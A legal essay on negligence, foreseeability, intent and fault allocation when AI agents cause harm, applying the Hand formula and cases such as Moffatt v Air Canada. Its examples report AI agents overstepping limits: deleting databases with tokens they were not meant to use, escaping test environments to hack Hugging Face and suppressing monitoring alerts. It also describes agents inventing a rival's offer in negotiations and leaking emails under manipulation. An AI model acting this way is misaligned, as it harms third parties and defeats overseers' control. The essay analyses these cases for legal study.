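If a court can describe the kitchen fire as "a personal injury caused by an AI agent", it can call almost any injury foreseeable. Rachum-Twaig sees this danger in broad descriptions, and it is real at the duty stage, where foreseeability would exclude hardly any physical injury from Abungu's category. But the same is true of driving. A driver owes a duty to everyone on the road, whether or not anyone could have predicted a particular crash, but an injured person still has to prove carelessness to hold the driver liable.

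At the later stages, the Restatement's test stops the description from becoming too general. The plaintiff has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken, and the risk of that harm has to be one of the reasons for taking it. Suppose the agent in the cold kitchen had left the stove alone and ordered an electric heater, and the courier delivering it slipped on an icy step and broke a leg. The courier would not have been there without the agent, and "a personal injury caused by an AI agent" describes the broken leg as well as the burns. But the reason to make an agent ask before it uses a stove is the danger of fire, and letting it order a heater is not careless. The resident with the burns would have a good claim against the developer, while the courier would have almost none.

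A plaintiff could try to get round this by alleging a vaguer failing, for example that the developer should have tested the agent more. Foreseeability would then be easier to prove, because almost any harm could be a reason for more testing. But the plaintiff would also have to prove factual cause by showing that more testing would have revealed this behaviour in time, which is hard, since even Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal how severe its models' misalignment was. Factual cause is much simpler to prove if the alleged failing is the missing stove check, because the agent would have had to ask and the resident was asleep.

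The test still leaves courts some discretion. In a case like *Doughty*, a judge has to decide whether a splash and an eruption are one risk or two, and the Restatement's wording does not settle this. This problem will be hardest when an agent uses ordinary things in a way that nobody knew was dangerous. The agent might run two household devices together and produce a toxic gas that no chemist had expected. That would be much closer to *Doughty* than the stove fire is, and the developer could fairly say that it had no reason to guard against a danger unknown to science.

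## What reasonable care requires when behaviour is hard to predict

A developer is not careless for failing to guard against a danger it had no way of knowing about. But most of the risks of AI agents are foreseeable, because developers know that an agent will occasionally do something destructive, even though they can't predict when or how. To decide whether a developer breached its duty, a court has to ask how much a reasonable company would have done to prevent such acts.

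### The Hand formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor while the man in charge of it was ashore, and it later sank. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Under his test, now known as the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < PL. Jurors usually hear only a general instruction about reasonable care, but the formula can help work out what that care might involve.

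Suppose a company's agent carries out 100,000 tasks a year, and once in every 50,000 tasks it commits a destructive act, such as deleting a customer's database, that causes a loss of $200,000. The expected loss is $400,000 a year. For $50,000 a year in staff time, the company could make the agent get a person's approval before it deletes anything. If this would stop every such act, it costs an eighth of the harm it prevents, and leaving it out is careless.

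The company's lawyer might describe the accident more narrowly, as one in which the agent's password had expired and it searched an unrelated file, found a token there and used it to delete a storage volume. If that exact sequence happens once in 10 million tasks, or once a century, the expected loss is $2,000 a year, and spending $50,000 to prevent it would be foolish.

### Adding up the routes to harm

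The larger figure is the right one, because the company pays for the confirmation step once and the step stops deletions by every route. Suppose there are 200 routes to a destructive act, each as rare as the one with the expired password. Together they produce one destructive act in every 50,000 tasks. A company that considered each route separately would reject the confirmation step every time, and its customers would lose $400,000 a year.

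The total should include only harm that the precaution would prevent. If the agent also sometimes emails private records to the wrong person, a plaintiff can't count those losses when arguing for a precaution that applies only to deletions.

The total can be estimated even though nobody can list the 200 routes. A motor insurer can estimate how many of its customers will crash without knowing how each crash will happen, and a company can similarly count the destructive acts in its logs. A rough estimate may be enough. With these figures, the confirmation step pays for itself if the agent does something destructive more than once in 400,000 tasks, so a jury would only have to decide whether the true rate was higher than that.

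### What users can notice

Users are less able to estimate the risk, because each sees only a few of a system's mistakes. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, considers tools that make a recommendation to a person, who then decides what to do. Some of these tools do things that people can also do, such as recognising a bus in a photograph, so their mistakes are easy to spot. More often, the tools are meant to find patterns that people can't see. If a diagnostic tool suggests a rare disease that a doctor had not considered, she may have no sound basis for deciding whether this is one of its mistakes.

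A doctor can't catch an AI tool's error by taking more care if no human could have detected it. Selbst therefore argues that a court has to look at the earlier decision to use the tool. If that decision was reasonable, perhaps because the tool makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, the court can't call her careless for missing the error without turning negligence into strict liability.

Users can catch some errors if the tool shows how it works. Selbst describes a model for predicting pneumonia deaths, designed to be inspectable, whose builders found that it rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, probably because these patients sought help early and received emergency treatment, but it made no medical sense as a reason to treat them less urgently. A doctor who saw this rule and followed it anyway could be careless. If the model had instead linked pneumonia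 to skin cancer, she would not have known how to interpret the link. Users can also learn from experience, as staff in the Duke hospital system did when they developed an intuition for a sepsis-detection tool. Courts could eventually expect similar skill from others.

Selbst's argument covers tools that leave the final decision to a person. An agent may act without such a person, but many of its errors are easier to recognise than a wrong diagnosis. Almost any engineer who saw a command to delete a live customer database would know that it was a mistake. Selbst similarly says that if the drone that learned to leave its circle had only been giving instructions to a human with a joystick, the human would have ignored them. Users often miss an agent's errors because nobody shows them the action in time, which is a problem a company can address.

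### What developers could find out

Rane explains why users are bad at predicting what AI systems will do. People predict one another by imagining what the other person thinks and wants. They do the same with software that sounds human, and this often misleads them. In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude was in charge of a vending machine and filled it with tungsten cubes, which a person would not do. Another system that seemed to recognise wolves in photographs had learned to recognise snow.

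Developers are better placed to find such mistakes but have little incentive to look, which is the paradox in Rane's title. Testing costs money and can delay a release, and a plaintiff's lawyer can use any record showing that the developer knew of a danger.

A developer can be negligent about a risk it didn't know of if a reasonable developer would have known of it, so reasonable care includes a duty to investigate. According to Lawfare, developers of the most advanced systems can already be liable for carelessness in how they develop, store or release them. A developer that never checked its agent for destructive behaviour would be careless in the same way as a haulage company that never inspected its brakes.

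The Hand formula can also help decide how much investigation is enough. Suppose again that the agent does something destructive once in 50,000 tasks. A developer that ran 1,000 tests would have only a 2% chance of seeing this, so a clean result would be very weak evidence that the agent is safe. For a 95% chance, it would need about 150,000 tests. At 50 cents each, these would cost $75,000, which is reasonable compared with a loss of $400,000 a year. For the same chance of seeing the exact route through the expired password, it would need about 30 million tests. These would cost $15 million, which is more than any court should expect a developer to spend.

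Well-chosen tests are much cheaper. If the agent does something destructive once in 500 tasks when its password fails, 1,500 tests with a broken password would give the same 95% chance of catching it for $750. A plaintiff who can point to a cheap test like this has a much better case than one who argues only that the developer should have tested more. But these figures assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and developers can't yet rely on that.

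Rane would give developers a stronger reason to investigate how their models behave by having courts presume that AI behaviour is more unpredictable than human behaviour. A company could rebut this presumption by publishing an analysis of its model's behaviour, or by showing that independent testers had tried the model on a representative range of real uses. Test results would then help a careful company in court as well as expose it to liability. A judge would still have to decide whether the tests were sound, which could be difficult when the experts disagree.

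In US courts, plaintiffs generally can't use safeguards that a company added after an accident as proof that it had been careless, partly because allowing such evidence would discourage companies from adding them. No equally general rule prevents plaintiffs from using a company's records of its own tests.

### When earlier incidents put a company on notice

A company has notice of a danger when it has information that would lead a reasonable company to expect that danger. The legal profession's experience with chatbots shows how notice can raise the standard of care. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) recounts *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. In early cases like this, lawyers often said they had not known that an AI system could make things up. From 2024, the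 American Bar Association and several state bodies published guidance telling lawyers to understand these tools' limitations before using them for clients. That excuse is now much weaker, and a client who loses a case because of an invented citation can point to the guidance as evidence of what a prudent lawyer would have known.

Restrepo and colleagues also argue that invented citations are foreseeable because a calculable mechanism inside language models helps produce them. Their evidence is a simplified model with made-up values for four types of content, so it does little to predict when a real system will fail. But a lawyer who has read about *Mata* can see the need to check citations without knowing the mechanism. More usefully, they observe that a long run of correct text can make a lawyer less careful just before an error appears, so checking only the first few paragraphs is not enough.

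*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that deployers know or ought to know that AI agents can cause harm by exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions, because published incidents have shown this. On this view, an agent's unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk, so a deployer can't use it as an excuse. The paper adds that staff at many organisations use agents without approval, and that directors ought to know about this risk too.

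An incident gives better notice of some dangers than others. After Crane published his account of the PocketOS deletion in April 2026, a software company that left powerful tokens where its agent could read them would have had trouble claiming that the danger was unknown. A hospital would learn little from the same account about how an agent might mishandle a patient's medication. An incident also gives notice only if it came before the harm and the company would reasonably have heard of it. A court could expect a bank with its own security team to read more of these reports than a small shop would.

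Developers publish system cards, which report how they tested a model and what went wrong. A developer can't plausibly deny knowing about a tendency that its own system card describes. Whether a deployer should have known about it depends on how clearly the card describes it and how much expertise the deployer has.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack relies heavily on notice. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably, had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped the test environment. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.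 Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If so, other companies had less notice than they could have had.

The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the court may never decide whether OpenAI was negligent. In a negligence case, signs of escape in the weeks before the attack would be strong evidence of what OpenAI should have known, but the 80 incidents would count only if they happened before the attack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's discovery, announced in October, that agents used inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. That discovery is relevant to what OpenAI should do now, but it is much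 weaker evidence of what the company should have known in July.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. In a negligence case, a jury might conclude that OpenAI's precautions were reasonable if the other labs took similar ones. But if all the labs knew about the danger, OpenAI could hardly argue that it was unforeseeable. Following common practice is also not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs responsible because the tugs had no working radio receivers and so missed storm warnings, even though tug companies did not generally supply receivers.

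Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes a negligence claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The state's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company. Warnings sent directly to a company are better evidence of notice than reports about other people's systems, if they concerned the kind of harm that followed.

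### Precautions that work without a complete specification

A company can limit the damage an agent does even if nobody can list everything the agent should avoid. Yao (2026) observes in *Acting with AI* that an agent may cause harm in a way that the user did not fully choose and the developer did not specifically foresee. The most useful precautions are therefore those that limit harm however it arises.

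Precautions are easier for a plaintiff to investigate than the model itself. Lior (2024) reports in *Holding AI Accountable* that AI companies often say they can't know how an algorithm reached a harmful decision. A plaintiff usually doesn't need that information to show that a precaution was missing.

| Precaution | What it does | How a plaintiff could prove it missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Finds dangerous tendencies before release | Compare the test records with a feasible test that reveals the behaviour |
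| Narrow permissions | Make some harmful acts impossible | Compare the access the agent had with the access its task needed |
| Confirmation steps | Let a person stop an act before it happens | Show from the logs that the command ran without effective approval |
| Monitoring | Stops a run that is going wrong | Measure the time between the first warning sign and the first response |
| Warnings | Let deployers and users protect themselves | Compare what the developer knew or should have known with what it told them |
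| Not deploying | Avoids the risk altogether | Show that the expected harm outweighed the benefit even with the other precautions |

Narrow permissions are often the easiest of these precautions to adopt. An access token with narrower permissions would have protected PocketOS's database, whatever the agent was trying to do. Blycha and colleagues argue that a responsible director could not approve an autonomous agent without limits on its authority and a way to revoke it. They are promoting their own system for registering and controlling agents, but simpler limits already exist. They mention an NVIDIA platform, launched in September 2026, that keeps each agent in an isolated environment and can quarantine one that tries to leave. A plaintiff could use a product like this to show that a precaution was available when the harm occurred.

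The usual defence is that the agent needed the access. An agent meant to clear out old files, for example, has to be able to delete them, so its deployer would have to take care in other ways, such as keeping backups the agent can't reach.

Confirmation steps can fail if there are too many. Selbst describes hospital software that warned about drug interactions so often that doctors began to ignore it or switch it off. Suppose staff in the earlier example approve nine out of ten destructive requests without reading them. The step then prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, or $40,000 a year, and is no longer worth its cost of $50,000. Asking only before irreversible acts would take less staff time, and people would be more likely to read each request. So a company can't prove it took care just by showing that someone clicked "approve". If the records show that staff usually approved requests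 within a second, a plaintiff could argue that the company should have designed the step better.

Monitoring also has to allow for the limits of human attention. Selbst's example is cars that drive themselves but hand control back when they run into trouble. People are so bad at taking over suddenly that some manufacturers planned to skip this level of automation. A company that assigned one employee to watch hundreds of agents would probably need automatic alerts and shut-offs as well. The California Attorney General says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. If a plaintiff proved a delay like that in a negligence case, it would be good evidence of inadequate monitoring, and nobody would have to explain the agents' reasoning.

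A warning helps only if the reader can act on it. "AI can make mistakes" is true but doesn't help a deployer decide what to change. Because people expect AI systems to make the mistakes humans make, a developer should describe the mistakes people would not expect. For example, it could warn that an agent may use any password it can read, even one unrelated to its task. A plaintiff would still have to show that someone would have read such a warning and acted on it, which is often hard. A warning is also a poor excuse for leaving in place a danger that the developer could easily have removed.

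Sometimes no precaution is good enough, and reasonable care means not using the agent at all. Suppose the agent in the example produces benefits worth $300,000 a year. If nothing could reduce the $400,000 of expected harm, running it would be careless. But if a confirmation step costing $50,000 stopped 80% of the destructive acts, the expected harm would fall to $80,000, and running the agent would be reasonable. Plaintiffs will find it hard to prove that a company should not have used an agent at all, because they have to challenge the value of the whole activity. It is easier to argue that the company should have kept the agent away from one task, or finished testing it first.

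### Harm that remains after due care

Even with the confirmation step, the agent will do something destructive about once every two and a half years. Suppose another precaution would prevent this but cost $100,000 a year. That is more than the $80,000 a year of harm it would prevent, so a reasonable company could leave it out. When the agent next deletes a customer's database, the company has taken due care, and the customer bears the $200,000 loss under negligence law.

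Negligence law has always accepted that some accidents are nobody's fault. Selbst worries that such accidents may become the norm when AI systems take over human decisions, because the systems are statistically certain to make errors that a careful person could have avoided.

Selbst illustrates this with a diagnostic tool that is much better than doctors at detecting a disease in men but only slightly better in women. Before the tool, a woman's family could recover damages if her doctor missed a diagnosis that a reasonable doctor would have made. With the tool, almost as many women die. But a doctor who relies on it is not careless, because it is safer overall for both sexes, so the families of these women can no longer recover damages.

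The families might have a claim against the developer instead. In Selbst's example, the doctor may not know about the difference because the developer tested only the tool's overall accuracy. A court could find that a reasonable developer would have tested it separately on women. But if the developer had done this, published the results and found no affordable way to improve the tool, the families would have no negligence claim against anyone.

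If an employee carelessly deletes a customer's database, the employer normally has to pay, even if it hired and trained the employee well. Selbst points out that negligence law makes no allowance for momentary lapses, so a usually careful employee can still be negligent. An AI agent that makes the same mistake can't be negligent, because it is not a legal person. If its deployer and developer took due care, the customer may lose a claim that an employee's mistake would have supported.

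Lawyers disagree about how serious a problem this is. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, says that companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties. Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, for the development and release of large general-purpose models, and notes that the US does little to regulate this work in advance. Negligence can at least require companies to take every precaution that is worth its cost, but this doesn't help a person who is injured even though the company correctly judged which precautions to take.

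Juries may not follow those calculations strictly. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected conduct as evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, and advises companies to document their risk controls. A jury that reasoned this way would compensate some people whose injuries no reasonable precaution would have prevented. If juries did so regularly, companies would face something close to strict liability, but could not reliably predict when it would apply.

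## Whether the law can treat a machine as having intentions

Fraud, theft and most serious crimes require proof of a state of mind, usually that the defendant acted on purpose or knew certain facts. In US tort law, a person intends a result if she acts in order to cause it, or acts knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. An AI agent can do things that look like fraud or theft when no human had that state of mind, and the agent is not a legal person. The victim's only claim may then be negligence, which doesn't depend on what anyone wanted.

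### The gap in hacking law

Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, prosecutors must prove that the defendant accessed a computer without authorisation or went beyond the access allowed. According to Justice Department guidance cited in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), they must also be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Some parts of the statute punish damage caused recklessly or even by accident, but only if the hacker accessed the computer intentionally.

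Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face or suggested it. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that if someone replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession attached. But Leonard Bailey, a former head of a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute. In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reported that some legal experts expect any criminal investigation to face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that the companies designed their models to hack other networks.

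Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, described this gap in a Bloomberg article in October 2026. Weil warned that an agent might do something for which a person could be prosecuted, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This fairly describes the hacking statute, but it is too broad if it includes negligence, because a company that carelessly gave an agent a route to the internet could be liable for negligence whatever anyone intended.

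Negligence is a poor substitute, though, because a hacked company's losses are mostly financial, and courts tend to dismiss negligence claims for financial loss alone. The hacking statute lets some victims sue, but they have to prove the same intentional access, and the statute expressly excludes claims for negligently designed software.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, argues that the gap is closing, because the first company whose agent hacked someone could say it had not known this was possible, but after several incidents no company can. But a developer can know that its agent tends to break out of tests without knowing about a particular break-in. Suppose an agent breaks out of one security test in 500 and its developer runs 5,000 tests a year. The developer can expect about ten break-outs, but doesn't know when they will happen or whose computers the agent will enter. The American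 Law Institute would limit "substantial certainty" to harm that threatens a particular person or a small, local group. Otherwise, the law would treat anyone who commissioned a skyscraper as intending the injuries that predictably happen on large building sites.

Kajunju's argument works better for recklessness, which means consciously taking a serious and unjustified risk. A developer that ran the 5,000 tests without cutting off internet access might well be reckless. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would go further and make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. According to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, the bill would also cover companies that operate agents, and would create both criminal and civil liability.

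### A lie that nobody ordered

Suppose a building firm tells an AI agent to win a contract to renovate a school. To lower the firm's bid, the agent asks a supplier for a better price on windows and writes that a rival supplier has offered them for $80,000. The agent's records show that no rival has made an offer, and nobody told the agent to lie. The supplier cuts its price from $100,000 to $82,000.

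In *The Phantom Agent* (2026), Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence between pairs of AI agents. The prompts set each side's aims but no bargaining tactics. The agents regularly invented budget limits and claimed costs that their instructions did not mention. The paper gives no figure for how often this happened, and its list of tactics also includes high opening offers, which are ordinary bargaining. A false claim about a rival's offer is more serious than a high opening offer because it is a statement of fact.

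To win a fraud claim, the supplier would generally have to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false, or did not care whether it was true, and meant the supplier to rely on it. On the tool view, which Ferguson's remarks about AI agents reflect, only people have intentions, so a court should ask what the firm's staff knew and intended. A manager who kept using the agent after reading earlier messages full of invented offers might be liable for fraud. If nobody at the firm knew, the fraud claim would fail.

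This approach never blames people for a state of mind they did not have, which is an advantage in criminal law. But it gives firms a reason to use an AI agent instead of a salesperson, because an employer normally has to pay when a salesperson lies to get it a better deal. It also rewards managers for not reading the agent's messages. Courts can partly remedy this through the doctrine of willful blindness, which lets them treat someone who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. The doctrine would not cover a manager who was too busy to check.

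One can reject the view that an AI agent is a tool without treating it as a person. Jason Allen and Florian Gamper do this in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Allen & Gamper on Artificial Intelligence, Liability and Agency* (2026). They still want liability to fall on humans or organisations.

### Objective standards for the people behind the agent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, accept that AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They worry that if liability depended on intention, using AI could make a company immune. They propose objective standards, which judge conduct regardless of anyone's state of mind. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program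 acted reasonably, even under a law that would hold a human liable only for acting knowingly or recklessly.

Ayres and Balkin's argument also depends on why the law sometimes requires proof of a person's actual thoughts. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about online threats, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were, because people might otherwise avoid lawful speech for fear of prosecution. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened into silence.

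A developer worried about defamation claims might stop its model from discussing politicians' misconduct at all, including misconduct that really happened. Ayres and Balkin reply that the public's interest in hearing speech does not protect a human who knowingly defames a politician, so it should not give AI programs special protection either. This answers only part of the objection, because their standard would also apply to developers who knew nothing of the false statement. The objection is stronger still for crimes, because convicting a manager of fraud for failing to check an agent's messages would treat her as a liar when she may only have been careless.

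In the supplier's case, the two methods can produce opposite results. Suppose the building firm had told the agent to be truthful, tested it and checked a sample of its messages. The firm would have to pay if the court presumed that the agent intended to deceive and held the firm responsible for its agent's conduct, but would probably win if the court asked only whether the firm had acted reasonably. Ayres and Balkin also argue that people should not be able to reduce their legal duty by replacing a human agent with an AI. That principle favours the presumption, because the firm would have had to pay for a salesperson's lie however well it had trained him.

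### Separating attribution from legal status

Gervais and Nay start from a different premise, that legal intent has never depended only on what someone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. Virginia's highest court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Corporations have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes by attributing an employee's state of mind to the company.

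Gervais and Nay separate three questions. Legal status concerns whether an AI system is a person with rights and duties, and they say it should not be. Attribution concerns whether its conduct should count as intentional under a particular legal rule, and which human or company should answer for it. Governance covers practical arrangements such as regulation and insurance. They argue that calling a machine's conduct intentional does not effectively make it a person, because attribution gives the system no rights, applies only to the legal rule in question, and leaves the company responsible.

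They offer five factors for deciding when to attribute intention, without saying how much weight to give each. The table applies these factors to the supplier's case.

| Factor | What a court would consider | The invented offer |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | Whether the system chose its own means | Strong: the agent came up with the lie |
| Goal persistence | Whether it adapted to obstacles and kept going | Strong if it lied only after honest requests failed |
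| Inducement of reliance | Whether its design invited trust | Strong if it wrote as the firm's representative |
| Opacity | Whether anyone can explain the behaviour | Mixed: the records show the statement was false, but not why the agent made it |
| Deployment context | Whether the setting was high-risk or the people vulnerable | Weak: the supplier is an experienced business |

Opacity and deployment context are reasons to make a claim easier to prove, not evidence that the agent was trying to deceive anyone. Using them this way fits Gervais and Nay's view of intent as a way to assign responsibility. But a firm would find it hard to predict how a court would combine such different considerations.

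Goal persistence is closer to what people normally mean by intention. In another experiment, Gervais and Nay asked an agent to build a small web server while missing software, file errors and other faults got in its way. In 50 trials, it never switched to a different goal, and it rarely repeated a command that had failed. They compare this to how courts infer a person's purpose from repeated, adaptive conduct. The results should be treated with some caution because Claude Code, an AI coding tool, designed much of the experimental setup and did the preliminary evaluation with little human direction.

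Even a reliable result of this kind would not be enough to prove fraud, because an agent can persistently try to win a contract without persistently trying to deceive. Better evidence would be that the agent told the firm "no other quotes received" and, a minute later, told the supplier about a rival's offer. If it did this in many negotiations, and only when the claim was useful, a court could call the deception intentional in the behavioural sense of a "goal" without deciding what happened inside the model.

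AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* describes a Rhode Island bill that would make this easier for plaintiffs by presuming that an AI system had whatever mental state a tort requires, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The building firm might rebut the presumption with an email that had misled the agent into thinking a rival offer existed. Gervais and Nay would not extend attributed intent to criminal law, where it would mean finding an AI system guilty when nobody can meaningfully punish it. They would instead prosecute people who recklessly deploy dangerous systems, and only in serious cases.

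### The comparison with an employee

Under the doctrine of *respondeat superior*, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits within the scope of the job. That scope includes assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, even if the employer never approved the particular act. Gervais and Nay think the same reasoning suits AI agents, because a company that gives an agent a broad task accepts the risk of how the agent carries it out, as it would with a person. Bargaining with suppliers was part of the agent's work, so the lie would fall within that scope.

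An AI agent has no agreed job description. A human buyer has an employment contract, some training and a sense of what colleagues would find unacceptable. The agent has a prompt telling it to win the contract, and whatever rules its developer and deployer added. Suppose it broke into a rival's computers to read the rival's bid. Under the American Law Institute's test, a human employee's act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee did not intend to serve the employer. This test depends on the employee's intention, and it is doubtful whether a machine has intentions. A court could ask instead whether the act helped with the task, but almost anything an agent does to win a contract would pass that test, including the break-in.

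It may also be unclear whose employee an AI agent is. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law assumes one person acting for another, while model trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape an AI agent's behaviour. Outsiders can also influence it. The paper cites agents that disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information after someone other than the owner said the request was urgent. A human employee who was deceived this way would still clearly have been working for the employer, whereas several companies may share the employer's role for an AI agent.

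Another problem with the comparison is that an employer is liable under this doctrine only if the employee committed a tort, and an AI agent can't commit one. On a literal reading, then, the firm isn't liable. To hold it liable, a court would have to adopt something like Ohm's substitution and ask whether the conduct would have been a tort if a human employee had done it.

Cheong and colleagues add that liability can't deter an AI agent, which has no savings, reputation or freedom to lose. This objection is weaker against making the employer pay. Injured people usually sue the employer anyway, because employees rarely have enough money, and the employer can restrict or replace a bad agent. Desai (2026) argues that modern software engineering may control AI agents better than the law disciplines human ones. The building firm could, for example, route every message from its AI agent through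 a server that blocks any mention of a rival's offer unless the firm has one on file, but it could not filter a salesperson's speech this way.

### Measuring a machine against a reasonable person

Ordinary negligence law avoids this difficulty by judging the developer or user, as Lawfare explains. But a court that adopted the employee comparison would have to judge the agent's own conduct even when nobody alleges deceit. If the building firm's agent misread a quotation and ordered 1,000 windows instead of 100, the court would need a standard for deciding whether this was careless.

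The law could hold the agent to the standard for a human buyer. Suppose human buyers carelessly make this mistake once in 1,000 orders and the agent makes it once in 10,000. Negligence law judges the particular act, not the average record, so each of the agent's mistakes would count as careless. Over 100,000 orders, the firm would pay for 10 mistakes instead of the 100 expected from human buyers. That seems fair to both sides, since the firm benefits from using a more reliable agent and the people harmed keep the claims they would have had against a human buyer's employer.

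The human standard works less well for tasks that people can't do. No human buyer compares millions of prices in a minute, so human practice doesn't show how many errors are acceptable. The standard may also be too low. If an AI agent can check every line of a long contract almost instantly, it seems odd to excuse a missed line because a tired person would have missed it too.

A court could also compare the agent with other AI agents. Cheong and colleagues object that AI agents have no professional standard of care like the one for lawyers or brokers. Many agents also run on the same few models and may share the same faults. If they all misread quotations in a certain format, the mistake would look normal. New models appear so often that a court might judge an agent by a standard that did not exist when the harm occurred.

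Ayres and Balkin reject comparing language models to humans in defamation cases. The law expects a journalist to check sources before publishing, but they wrote in 2024 that a language model generates text by prediction and does not check sources. They would compare it with a badly designed product and ask whether its designers had tested it and added suitable filters. Their description is now out of date, because many AI systems can search for sources before they answer. A court could reasonably ask why a system that was able to check a damaging claim did not do so.

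Ramakrishnan suggests a rule that avoids defining a reasonable machine. If a model behaved much like a person committing an intentional tort or a crime, or clearly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless. The invented offer would probably qualify. The jury would treat the agent's conduct as evidence about the developer's care, and could still find that the developer had been careful. This seems more workable than giving the machine its own standard of care. It helps least with ordinary mistakes like the window order, which do not resemble a crime and may not clearly violate safety expectations.

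### Output that courts have attributed to companies

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia reached its decision without needing a theory of machine intent. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions.

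The tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its site. The claim was negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement but not an intent to deceive. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had not told the tribunal how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need to know. The decision does not bind other courts.

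In June 2026, a court in Munich attributed to Google the output of its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results. It did so without finding that anyone had intended the output. The effect of such a ruling depends partly on the remedy the claimant seeks. German courts can generally order a company to stop making an unlawful false statement without finding the company at fault, but damages usually require intent or negligence.

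The security expert Bruce Schneier defends this kind of attribution by comparing the software with human staff. In a passage quoted by TidBITS's *People and Companies Should Be Legally Liable for Their AI Agents*, he argues that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries it hired people to write. The comparison is convincing for published text, because the company chose to publish it under its own name. It helps less with hacking, where the law requires a state of mind as well as an act.

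The window supplier's case falls between the two. A court could follow *Moffatt* and treat the invented offer as the building firm's own statement. If the firm had failed to take reasonable care, the supplier could then claim negligent misrepresentation without proving that anyone meant to deceive it. But some US courts allow this claim only against people in the business of supplying information or people who have a special relationship with the listener. A firm bargaining for a lower price usually fits neither description. In those courts the supplier would probably need to prove fraud, which would require persuading the judge that the firm knew what its agent's records showed.

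## Dividing fault among developer, deployer and user

A plaintiff suing for negligence does not have to show what a machine intended, but still has to show who was careless. When an AI agent causes harm, the developer, the deployer and the user can each blame the other two. Some philosophers have concluded that in such cases nobody is to blame. Courts more often divide the blame, which requires evidence of how much each party's choices contributed to the harm.

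### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in 2004 and called it the "responsibility gap". *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) discusses his argument, which is roughly that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could predict and control it. The maker of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do after it has learned from experience, and its operator cannot control what it has learned. The argument concludes that nobody is responsible, since the machine can't be responsible either.

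Negligence law requires less than the premises do. A developer need not have predicted the particular act, only a harm of that general kind. Users can choose which task to give an agent even if they can't control how it reasons. Matthias was also writing about machines that keep learning after they are sold. Many current models keep the same weights after release, so their developers can at least test the model that people will use.

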